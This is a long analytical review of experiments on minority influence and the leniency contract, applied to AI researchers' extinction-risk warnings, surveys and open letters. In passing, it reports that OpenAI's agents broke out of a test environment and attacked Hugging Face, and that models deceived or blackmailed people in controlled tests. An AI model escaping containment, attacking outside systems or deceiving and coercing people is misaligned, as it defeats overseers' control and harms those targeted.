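So the typical minority did change some minds on the disputed issue. The leniency contract allows for this when people don't care much about the issue, but people don't always resist a minority's view on it.

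The larger indirect effect is harder to interpret. Wood and colleagues' indirect measures include disguised questions about the disputed issue itself, like the pollution question described earlier. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, gives a different example, a question about an issue only tangentially related to the message. For the parents' association, the first kind of question would ask whether children can learn all they need during the school day, and the second would ask about spelling tests. If the larger effect came mostly from disguised questions about the focal attitude, it would show that people agreed with minorities more than they admitted, but it would be little evidence that related attitudes change while the focal one stays the same.

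The gap between direct and indirect influence also depended on the kind of minority. It appeared when experimenters described the minority as an unusual social group, such as gay students or a feminist organisation that held protest marches. When they described it only by its size, such as 18% of the population, people agreed with it about equally on direct and indirect measures.

This counts somewhat against the leniency contract. Many participants would probably have seen gay students or feminist marchers as outsiders, whereas an unnamed 18% of the population could include people just like them. If so, the gap appeared for the minorities that the contract says people will dismiss. But the comparison sorted minorities by how deviant they seemed, not by whether participants counted them as fellow members. Participants who were given only a percentage also had no particular person whose feelings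 they needed to spare. And the meta-analysis came out three years before Alvaro and Crano's experiments on leniency, so it can't show whether in-group minorities have more indirect influence than out-group ones.

### Insiders and outsiders compared

David and Turner (1996), in *Studies in Self-Categorization and Minority Conversion*, directly compared insiders and outsiders in two experiments, using groups that mattered in participants' real lives. Each message came from a majority or a minority of either the participants' own group or another one. One experiment measured attitudes immediately and again later, and the other compared public answers with private ones.

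Messages from outsiders backfired, moving participants towards a more extreme version of their own group's position. This shift persisted when participants answered later or in private. David and Turner describe the delayed and private influence of in-group minorities as mostly comparative. The minorities had more influence on those measures than on immediate or public ones, but this doesn't mean that they had no influence at first and then converted everyone.

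These results are good evidence that group membership matters, but they fit self-categorization theory at least as well as the leniency contract. In self-categorization theory, people are influenced by those they see as similar to themselves, so courtesy or a bargain isn't needed to explain the influence. David and Turner also chose attitudes closely tied to the groups' identities, for which Crano's model predicts that leniency should break down. If in-group minorities can have a delayed effect even on these attitudes, leniency may not be the cause.

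*No guts, no glory* (Baron, 2006) reported a very different result. Participants read the transcript of a jury in which four people argued for conviction and two for acquittal. In the second of two studies, Baron varied whether the two dissenters belonged to the participants' own group, which had a negligible effect on how persuasive the dissenters were.

Crano's model can accommodate this result. Whether a defendant is guilty is a question of fact, and the model predicts that outsiders are at less of a disadvantage on such questions. The participants also only read about a jury, so they had no relationship with the dissenters to protect. Both points seem reasonable, but while they keep the result from counting against the model, they don't make it evidence in favour.

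The dissenters' courage mattered more. They were more persuasive when they faced harassment, although in some cases only when their arguments were weak. This is compatible with the idea that disparaging a dissenter protects the majority's attitudes, because the contract is about the listener's own hostility, and these participants only read about someone else's. If a few parents shouted at the father, they might protect their own views while convincing everyone else in the room that he really believes what he says.

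### The search for displacement

A group of German psychologists has studied the same phenomenon. In *Lateral attitude change*, Glaser, Dickel and colleagues (2015) use the title term for a message's effects on attitudes related to the one it addresses (the focal attitude). They call it generalization when the focal attitude changes too, and displacement when it doesn't. The leniency contract predicts displacement.

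Their own explanation does not involve groups. A message first changes a person's automatic reaction to its subject, and the reaction spreads to linked subjects. The person then consciously accepts or rejects it. Accepting is the default and leads to generalization. But if she rejects it for a reason that applies only to the message's subject, her attitudes to linked subjects can still change.

Linne (2024) illustrates this with a used-car dealer who praises an electric car. A customer who distrusts the dealer may like the car no better but come away with a better opinion of bicycles, since her distrust of the dealer gives her no reason to think badly of them. Her opinion of the dealer's other cars shouldn't improve, because she has reason to be wary of those too.

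This predicts more exactly than Crano's model which attitudes will change. Suppose the parents reject the father's view because they think children need practice. That is also a reason to keep spelling tests, so support for the tests shouldn't fall. If they reject his view only because hardly anyone shares it, they have no such reason to keep supporting the tests. The model may also cover delayed change, which its sixth postulate addresses in a project description from DFG, the German research funder.

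Displacement has been hard to produce, however. *Lateral attitude change* (Linne, Glaser and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which 471 people saw positive and negative ratings of products. The ratings changed participants' opinions of those products and of similar ones, with larger changes for more similar products. The researchers also told some participants not to trust the ratings, hoping that they would reject the change, but this only weakened the generalization to similar products. Linne later counted the third experiment as some support for displacement, but the 2020 summary reports weaker generalization in all three.

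The 2024 experiment borrowed a design from Steele and Ostrom, who in 1974 asked people to sentence a criminal, told them that the judge had imposed a very harsh sentence, and let them decide again. The judge's decision affected the sentences they gave in a second case more than it affected their sentences in the first. In Linne's version, 124 students graded an essay about Freud or Pavlov. They then learned that a professor had given it either 1.0, the best possible grade, or 3.7, close to the worst pass. They graded it again, and then graded a different student's essay about the other man. Students in a pilot study had given the essays a little over 2 on average, so either grade from the professor should have looked absurd. Linne expected the professor's grade to affect how students graded the second essay but not how they regraded the first.

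The table gives the average grades after students heard about the professor. Lower numbers are better.

| Students | First essay, generous professor | First essay, harsh professor | Second essay, generous professor | Second essay, harsh professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 124 | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.90 | 2.32 |
| The 59 who changed their first grade | 1.84 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| The 65 who kept it | 2.43 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 2.37 |

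Across all the students, the professor affected both essays, which is generalization. Displacement appears only in the bottom row, and Linne found it by dividing the students after the fact. The first half of that row is also true almost by definition, because the row includes only students who left their first grade unchanged.

The effect on the grade students gave the second essay is more interesting because it was large, at 0.73 of a standard deviation, but there are simpler explanations than displacement. The students had already committed to a grade for the first essay and may have wanted to be consistent, whereas they had no earlier grade to defend for the second. They may also have concluded that the department marks generously or harshly, which would be a sensible reason to mark the next essay differently. Steele and Ostrom similarly explained their own result as a shift in the scale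 people were using. None of these explanations requires leniency, and the source was an authority, not a dissenter.

The experiment also cast some doubt on the idea, shared by Alvaro and Crano, that people absorb a message first and reject it afterwards. If that were right, the professor's grade should have changed students' automatic reactions to both essay writers, even among students who kept their first grade. But on a timed sorting task meant to measure such reactions, the grade seemed to affect these students' reactions mainly to the second writer. Linne points out that the task may not measure automatic reactions, so this result is far from decisive.

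### A replication in Bielefeld

In *Lateral Attitude Change*, Bohner, Linne and colleagues (2020) tried to produce displacement with an in-group minority. They describe the experiment as a conceptual replication of Alvaro and Crano's Study 2, meaning they tested the same idea with different materials.

The researchers recruited 180 students at Bielefeld University. About two thirds read five strong arguments against an unconditional basic income and learned that the arguments came from either a 20% minority or an 80% majority of Bielefeld students. The rest, a control group, read only a short informative text about basic income. All the students then rated basic income and four other proposals on scales from −100 to +100. The other proposals were quotas for women in senior management, a later move to secondary school, teaching children with mental disabilities alongside other children, and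 more online grocery shopping.

The average rating of basic income was +25 in the control group, −9 among students who had heard from the majority, and −6 among those who had heard from the minority. Both differences from the control group were statistically significant, but the difference between the two sources was far from significant. Neither source had a significant effect on attitudes to any of the other four proposals.

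Bohner and colleagues argue that the experiment could not test displacement, because displacement requires students to first resist the message about basic income, and they did not. This is a fair point about their own theory, but the leniency contract predicts that resistance. It says an in-group minority should leave the focal attitude unchanged and shift a related one. In the experiment, the in-group minority changed the focal attitude and not the related one.

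Of the 122 students who read the arguments, 35 couldn't correctly say afterwards whether the source was a majority or a minority. Leaving them out didn't change the results for explicit attitudes, so confusion about the source doesn't seem to explain those results. Bohner and colleagues suggest instead that German students may identify less with their university than American students do, so fellow students might not feel like much of an in-group.

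It seems at least as likely that the students had no firm attitude to defend. The control group's ratings of basic income had a standard deviation of 56, so if they were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the students would have disliked the idea without reading any arguments against it. The leniency contract applies only to attitudes that people care about, and under Crano's wider model, in-group minorities should be persuasive when attitudes are weak.

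The links between the issues may also have been too weak. In pilot work, the researchers looked for proposals that were close to basic income on a map of attitudes but that people saw as unrelated to it, as in the 1997 experiments. They found no clear case, though the proposal about children with disabilities came nearest, and attitudes to it didn't change either. Bohner and colleagues point out that earlier studies found generalization mainly between issues that people could easily see were related, such as recycling and climate change, and not between distant ones, such as gun control and climate change. This may explain why attitude change didn't spread in Bielefeld, but it makes Alvaro and Crano's original result more surprising, since their participants saw no connection between the two issues.

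The experiment had no out-group minority and didn't measure counterarguing, so it tests the outcome the contract predicts but not whether leniency produces it.

### How small an effect these experiments could miss

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. An experiment with two groups of n people each has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass that threshold 80% of the time.

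| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Alvaro and Crano, Study 1 | 74, if there were three equal groups | 0.46 |
| Alvaro and Crano, Study 2 | 26 if three groups, 39 if two | 0.78 or 0.63 |
| Alvaro and Crano, Study 3 | 22 if three groups, 33 if two | 0.84 or 0.69 |
| Bohner and colleagues | About 60 | 0.51 |
| Linne, all students | About 62 | 0.50 |
| Linne, students who kept their first grade | About 32 | 0.70 |

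In a small experiment, an estimated effect also has to be large to be statistically significant. If Study 2 had three equal groups, the difference between two of them had to be about 0.55 or more. If the true effect was 0.3, any significant estimate would have been nearly twice that or more.

With about 60 people per group, Bohner and colleagues had roughly an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.55 on any one of the related attitudes, but only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. So if their proposals were linked to basic income closely enough, the Bielefeld result is good evidence against an indirect effect as large as the one Study 2 needed, but weak evidence against a modest one.

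The contract's main prediction, that one attitude will change more than another, is even harder to test because the difference between two answers usually varies more than either answer does. For example, if people's answers on the two issues correlate at 0.3, the figures in the table rise by a factor of 1.18. The smallest gap between the two changes that Study 1 could reliably detect would then be about 0.54. For Study 2, which had three groups, it would be about 0.92.

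Researchers would need about 392 people in each group to detect an indirect effect of 0.2. An experiment that compares a majority, an in-group minority and an out-group minority would need nearly 1,200 people in total.

### Other explanations of the same pattern

Wood and colleagues think people resist minorities because they don't want to see themselves as on the same side. They tested this by telling students that a group many of them despised shared their opinion. The students had earlier rated how important it was to them to be unlike the Ku Klux Klan and a group called the Radical Lesbian Feminists. About a month later, some were told that the Klan agreed that anyone willing to work hard can succeed, and others were told that the feminists opposed considering an employee's sex in promotion decisions.

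Students who defined themselves against the group interpreted the statement in a way that gave them more reason to disagree with it. When they had to state this interpretation before giving their opinion, their opinion moved 1.42 points away from the group's on an 11-point scale, compared with a change of only 0.07 points when they gave their opinion first.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Among students who gave their interpretation first, those who cared little about being unlike the group also moved away, by 0.82 points, and the difference between 0.82 and 1.42 wasn't significant. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Almost all the movement was away from the feminists, and students told that the Klan agreed with them didn't move on average.

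Even if this explanation is right about such groups, it may not apply to the father, whom the other parents like and respect. Asking the parents about homework in a way that doesn't seem connected to his campaign would help distinguish this explanation from leniency. Their answers should reveal a shift in attitude if they are merely reluctant to side with him, but should still show no shift if the leniency contract protects their attitude to homework.

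Wood also describes an experiment by Lundgren and Prislin that bears on courtesy. People who wanted to make a good impression on a discussion partner chose to read arguments for the partner's view, had more favourable thoughts about it, and expressed attitudes closer to it. They kept those attitudes when they answered privately. This supports the idea that wanting to get along with someone can affect how people think about an issue. But here it changed the attitude under discussion, which should not change according to the leniency contract.

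Another possibility is that the focal attitude changes but the questionnaire doesn't detect it. Wood and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Allen and Wilder told people that everyone else would refuse to "go out of [their] way" to help another person if it meant giving up some pleasure. Participants took the phrase to mean risking one's life, which let them agree. Similarly, a mother who hears the father might still tick "strongly support homework" but mean ten minutes of reading instead of an hour of worksheets. Her support for spelling tests would then fall because her view of homework had changed. Researchers could check this by asking parents how much homework they had in mind.

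Robin Martin and Miles Hewstone argue that minority influence depends on how carefully people think. In their account, people with little reason to think about an issue tend to go along with the majority. People with a moderate reason think more carefully about a minority's message than a majority's, and people to whom the issue matters a great deal think carefully about both. Baron compared the minority with a jury that argued unanimously for acquittal and could not confirm that people process a minority's arguments more carefully. This isn't a serious problem for Martin and Hewstone's account, since they expect the effect only under some conditions.

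Careful thought and lenient listening should have the most different effects when the arguments are weak. A careful listener should notice the weakness, while a lenient one, who lets arguments pass unchallenged, should be influenced nearly as much as by strong arguments. In Crano's model, indirect influence occurs only when the arguments are strong. This fits careful thought better than leniency, unless courtesy stops people from inventing objections but not from noticing obvious flaws.

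Zakary Tormala and his colleagues study how people judge their own resistance to persuasion. A mother might realise that she dismissed the father's case mostly because hardly anyone agrees with him, and decide that this was a poor reason. She would still support homework, but with less confidence, and the next good argument against it might persuade her. This could explain delayed change on the focal issue without any change in related attitudes. To test this account against leniency, researchers could convince some parents that it is sensible to give little weight to views that few people hold. If Tormala's account is right, those parents should not lose confidence in this way and should be harder to persuade later. The leniency contract gives no reason to expect a difference. But doubts about homework don't explain why anyone would turn against spelling tests in the meantime. At most, Tormala's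 account would replace cognitive rebalancing, which Jung and Bramson regard as a conjecture.

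## Whether AI risk warnings from machine learning researchers fit the model

Most experiments on the leniency contract gave students a message from a source the researchers had invented. Jacob Coxon, a real dissenter, spent three years training models at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He is one of several people who research or build machine learning systems and warn that AI could kill everyone.

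Crano's model applies to a machine learning researcher's warning about AI risk only if the audience counts the researcher as a member of its group, sees the view as uncommon, holds a settled opinion against it, and doesn't feel that it threatens the group. The model also works best when the arguments are strong and the question is a matter of opinion. How many of these conditions hold depends on the audience and the warning.

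### What the warnings ask people to believe

The best-known early warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. In it, AI experts and public figures declared in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no argument that the risk is real. This fits the model poorly, because the model describes people who hear a minority's arguments and don't rebut them. Readers of the statement can defer to the signatories or ignore them, but they have no arguments to rebut.

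Employees of the leading AI companies published a longer letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. A copy of the public list of signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows that 1,134 people had signed it that day, 267 of them anonymously. The text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, opens with the hope that AI could create a much better future. The signatories then write that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this research. They don't mention extinction, and as The Decoder points out, they want the ability to brake if necessary but don't call for a pause.

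The letter asks for a policy, so support for that policy is the focal attitude. If a reader becomes more supportive of government control over the pace of AI, that is direct influence, because the signatories wanted that change.

One of the responses to Coxon comes closer to fitting the model. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though he thought the risk from today's models was low. That account reports his claim about extinction but no policy proposal from him, so support for regulation could count as a related attitude. Coxon himself called for more coordination between companies and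 suggested they might have to limit AI capabilities for a while.

### Whether listeners count the speaker as one of them

The model is most likely to fit when the audience is other machine learning researchers, who share the speaker's profession. Some evidence suggests that this shared profession matters to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites earlier work in which machine learning researchers preferred reading about AI risk in material aimed at their own field, usually written by other machine learning researchers. But this material was also more technical and less philosophical, so its style may explain the preference better than who wrote it.

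A profession also contains smaller groups. A professor who trains models to read medical scans may see a company's safety staff as a separate group whose job is to worry about risk. She would find it harder to dismiss Coxon this way, because he worked on building the models. As with David and Turner's feminists, whether the listener sees the speaker as in-group depends largely on where the listener draws the boundary.

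Most of the public will see these speakers as experts and may defer to them, or distrust them because AI companies pay them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited this suspicion in an interview that SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. Neither deference nor distrust is the leniency that members of a group show each other. A speaker can appeal to a wider group, as Coxon did when he wrote that AI could kill "us all", but someone who reads about him in a newspaper has no relationship with him to protect.

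### How common the alarmed view is

The largest recent evidence comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the fourth in a series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10%. It removed those it had invited by mistake and analysed the other 1,580.

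The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least a 25% chance.

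The median in 2023 was 5%, but answers changed less than the rise in the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few people change their answers, and the mean rose only from 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 38% to 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, already gave at least a 10% chance.

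The question behind these figures covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human power, which people could survive, so the figures don't mean that half the field puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Other surveys use a much lower bar for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, where more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to qualify.

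People can also assign a probability to disaster without being alarmed by it. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The table shows how much the answer depends on what counts as alarm. The Cybernews figures come from an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The rest come from Portfolio.

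| Measure of alarm | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | AI Impacts, 2024 | 51% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals | AI Impacts, 2024 | 46% |
| Wants the most advanced AI to develop more slowly | Cybernews, 2026 | Nearly 40% |
| Would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly | AI Impacts, 2024 | 34% |
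| Expects an extremely negative effect on humanity | Cybernews, 2026 | 9.7% |
| Names existential risk as the main concern | Separate study of over 4,000 researchers | 3% |

The last figure is low partly because someone can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something else. The questions about pace seem most relevant to the dispute, because Coxon thinks the risk is high enough that the field should change course. On those questions, people who shared his view were a minority of about a third in 2024.

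Researchers who warn about AI risk may not be a minority now. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This survey and the AI Impacts survey used different samples and wording, so they can't establish a trend. A shift in opinion is plausible, though, because the AI Impacts respondents answered long before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

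The low response rate adds more uncertainty, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If only 30% of those who didn't reply would have given a risk of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30%, or about 32%. There could also be a bias in the other direction. The researchers who ran the survey think it underrepresents people at the frontier companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

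### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The leniency contract depends less on how many people dissent than on how many the listener thinks dissent. A researcher might put the risk at 10%, assume that most of her colleagues would find that figure absurd, and so see Coxon as a lone dissenter even if half the field shares her estimate. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

There are some signs that people in AI voice less concern in public than they feel. The Center for AI Safety introduced its statement by saying that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Coxon says that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article says the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until the summer of 2026. These are only impressions.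 A better test would be to ask researchers to give their own answers and to guess their colleagues' answers.

Coxon, though, presents his warning as a view that other AI developers share. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also thinks staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well, while many at OpenAI haven't fully absorbed them. If he is right, the same warning could be a majority view at Anthropic and a minority view at OpenAI.

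"Pacing the Frontier" is the hardest of these warnings to describe as coming from a minority. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because OpenAI supports the letter, an engineer there may agree with it for the same reasons that people comply with majorities and bosses. The endorsements also undermine the bargain the model proposes, since these signatories may well get their way.

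Most Americans share the concern about extinction. In a September 2026 poll of about 2,100 adults that Kommersant's *Politico* reports, 63% saw a real risk that AI could destroy humanity. Experts are more hopeful. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. A researcher who warns of extinction therefore disagrees with many other experts but agrees with much of the public.

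### Whether researchers have a settled view to defend

Many machine learning researchers may have no firm view about extinction to defend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

The AI Impacts survey also suggests that opinions about the future of AI are unsettled. Respondents thought there was an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The definitions differ, and the survey team says it doesn't know why the gap is so large, but people who had thought both questions through would probably have given closer dates.

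If opinions are this weakly held, a colleague's warning can change them directly under Crano's wider model. The leniency contract would then apply mainly to researchers with a firm opinion that the risk is negligible. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less, though a low estimate isn't always firmly held.

### Whether the warnings threaten the field

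A warning of extinction can threaten researchers' self-image, because it implies that their life's work is dangerous. It can also threaten their jobs and funding if it leads to a slowdown. Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", which his former colleagues could easily take as an accusation.

"Pacing the Frontier" was more careful. It praised AI's potential first, blamed competition between companies and countries, and asked for tools that nobody has to use yet. A researcher can accept all of this and still think well of her work. She can also accept the danger and think well of her work if she believes she is reducing it. In the SMARTmania interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Portfolio reports that 72% of the AI Impacts respondents wanted more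 research on AI safety, which would respond to the danger by giving researchers more to do.

So the threat depends partly on what the speaker wants done. But a prediction that everyone will die is, in a more literal sense, as threatening as a message can be. Hubinger's warning resembles the treasurer's news that the parents' association was bankrupt, a case for which the model yields no clear prediction. His colleagues are less able to check the warning than the parents were, because they have no equivalent of the association's accounts.

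### Estimating the risk and deciding whether to accept it

Whether AI will kill everyone is a question of fact, but nobody can settle it in advance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists AI researchers' estimates of the chance, from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who gives a much lower figure because she expects governments to intervene may agree with Williams about what would happen if they didn't.

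How much risk to accept is a question of value. Two researchers might agree that the chance of disaster is 10% but disagree about whether the hope of curing diseases justifies the risk. The AI Impacts results suggest that many people separate the question of how likely disaster is from the question of how much risk to accept. Among respondents, 34% preferred faster development, 34% preferred slower, and 29% preferred the current pace, so 63% didn't want AI to slow down. At the same time, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% must have belonged to both groups, since the two figures add up to 114%.

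Crano's model predicts that insiders will have less indirect influence on estimates of the risk, and that researchers will have a reason to listen to outsiders on that question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts in which three mathematics professors gave the highest estimates, putting the risk at 60–80%. Under the model, insiders have the advantage on the question of how much risk to accept. But real warnings often combine the two questions, as the 2023 statement does by covering both the existence of a risk and its place among the world's priorities.

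### How colleagues have answered

Several well-known researchers, including Hubinger, agreed with Coxon. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. Their friendly reception of Coxon's warning isn't leniency, because they agree with him.

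Insiders have also had reasons to keep quiet. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote a letter asking companies to allow open criticism. The Hill reports that the signatories objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking, and that six of them (46%) stayed anonymous. When "Pacing the Frontier" launched in 2026, 24% of its signatories were anonymous. The lower share may mean that speaking out has become safer, but the 2024 letter criticised employers, whereas employers supported the 2026 one. In both cases, signatories may have been hiding their names from managers rather than from fellow researchers.

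Some critics explain the warnings by pointing to the people who give them. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has built and researched AI, traces the warnings to the ideologies of the technology industry. The origin of a belief doesn't show that it's false, and in the model's terms this criticism is closer to source derogation than to counterarguing. Still, it's fair to ask about people's motives when their authority is most of the evidence they offer.

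Others argue with the claim itself:

- **The evidence is weak.** Some of the Nordic researchers said this, and Financial Express points out that the tests in which models deceived or blackmailed people were controlled experiments. The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to say that such behaviour happens only in simulations, but breaking into a company is still very far from killing everyone.
- **The technology isn't close.** In the Cybernews poll, 52% thought that AI needs a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. If they're right, there may be more time to prepare, and today's systems may reveal little about the dangerous ones. But a later danger is still a danger.
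- **The numbers mean little.** Nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented event from past frequencies, and Hinton himself says that nobody knows how to estimate it. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it applies to confident low estimates as much as to high ones.
- **The warnings distract from present harms.** Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who think they draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. This could be true even if the risk of extinction is real, so it is an argument about priorities and doesn't show that the risk is small.

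These are serious arguments, and under the leniency contract a lenient audience wouldn't argue against the warnings. But people who reply in public usually have the strongest views, and the model is about ordinary members of the group. Finding out whether those members are lenient would require recording what they think when they hear a colleague's warning.

### A verdict on each condition

The model would best fit a case in which a university researcher who firmly believes AI risk is negligible hears a respected colleague argue otherwise without asking for any policy, but few of the famous warnings resemble this.

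| Condition | Machine learning researchers | General public |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a fellow member | Met, unless they see safety staff as a separate group | Not met |
| The view is uncommon | Not met for a 10% risk; met in 2024 for slowing down, but perhaps not now | Not met in the United States |
| The audience has a settled opposing opinion | Met for some | Probably not met for most |
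| The view doesn't threaten the group | Doubtful for Coxon's warning; mostly met for the 2026 letter | Unclear, since the danger would include everyone |
| The question is one of opinion | Not met for the estimate; met for how much risk to accept | The same |
| The arguments are strong | Not met by the 2023 statement, which has none; disputed for the rest | The same |
| The audience expects the dissenters to fail | Plausible for a lone colleague; not met for the 2026 letter | Unclear |
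| The audience is lenient | Mixed public replies; private reactions unknown | Unknown |

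## Whether such warnings shift views on regulation more than on extinction risk

Suppose a machine learning researcher firmly believes that the chance of AI causing human extinction is negligible, and opposes new rules on AI. A colleague who holds the uncommon view that the risk is serious gives her strong arguments for it but doesn't mention regulation. The leniency contract predicts that she will keep her estimate of the risk but become more supportive of regulation. Her estimate is the focal attitude, and her view on regulation is a related attitude if researchers who take the risk more seriously also tend to favour regulation.

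A test could compare researchers who hear a warning from an in-group minority with researchers who hear no warning. Those who hear it should support regulation more, while both groups give about the same estimate of extinction risk. The same text from a majority or an out-group minority shouldn't have this effect. If cognitive rebalancing follows, the risk estimates of those who heard the in-group minority may also rise some weeks later.

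If the colleague asks for regulation, a rise in support for it is direct influence. Ordinary persuasion could explain that rise, so it would not be evidence for or against leniency. Most of the famous warnings therefore can't be used to test for leniency, including the July 2026 letter, which included a request for government action. Other warnings may imply such a request, for example by saying that somebody has to stop these companies.

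It's also hard to show that an estimate stayed the same. Suppose a warning raises everyone's estimate by 2 percentage points, and answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. The shift is 0.1 of a standard deviation, and an experiment would need nearly 1,600 people per group to detect it reliably. But someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 3% would now think a disaster three times as likely, which is an obvious reason to want more regulation.

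### What experiments on AI warnings have found

No published experiment seems to test the leniency contract on AI warnings. The closest studies measure some of the relevant attitudes but don't vary whether the warning comes from an in-group minority.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest studies, three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

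The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that such headlines distract people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, people who had read only about existential risk also rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

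Concern about immediate harms is a related attitude here, because the existential headlines didn't mention those harms. The headlines reliably changed the attitude they addressed and may have changed the related one slightly in the same direction, which looks more like generalization than displacement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the findings are evidence against distraction in individual readers but don't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

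Hoes and Gilardi also included measures related to regulation. Their first experiment had a petition for responsible AI development, and their second asked about support for AI governance and policies. The article doesn't report results for these measures because it focuses on distraction, but the data are public, so other researchers could check whether policy support rose more than risk ratings did. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that leniency was the cause, because participants read news headlines rather than messages from fellow group members.

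*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a "Doomsday" condition to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views. Ninety-seven Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI, and their perceptions of AI shifted substantially. They answered questions about the loss of human control and whether safety testing works, among other things, but not about regulation. A question about regulation would have measured direct influence, because participants had read in one of the texts that "immediate, proactive measures are needed".

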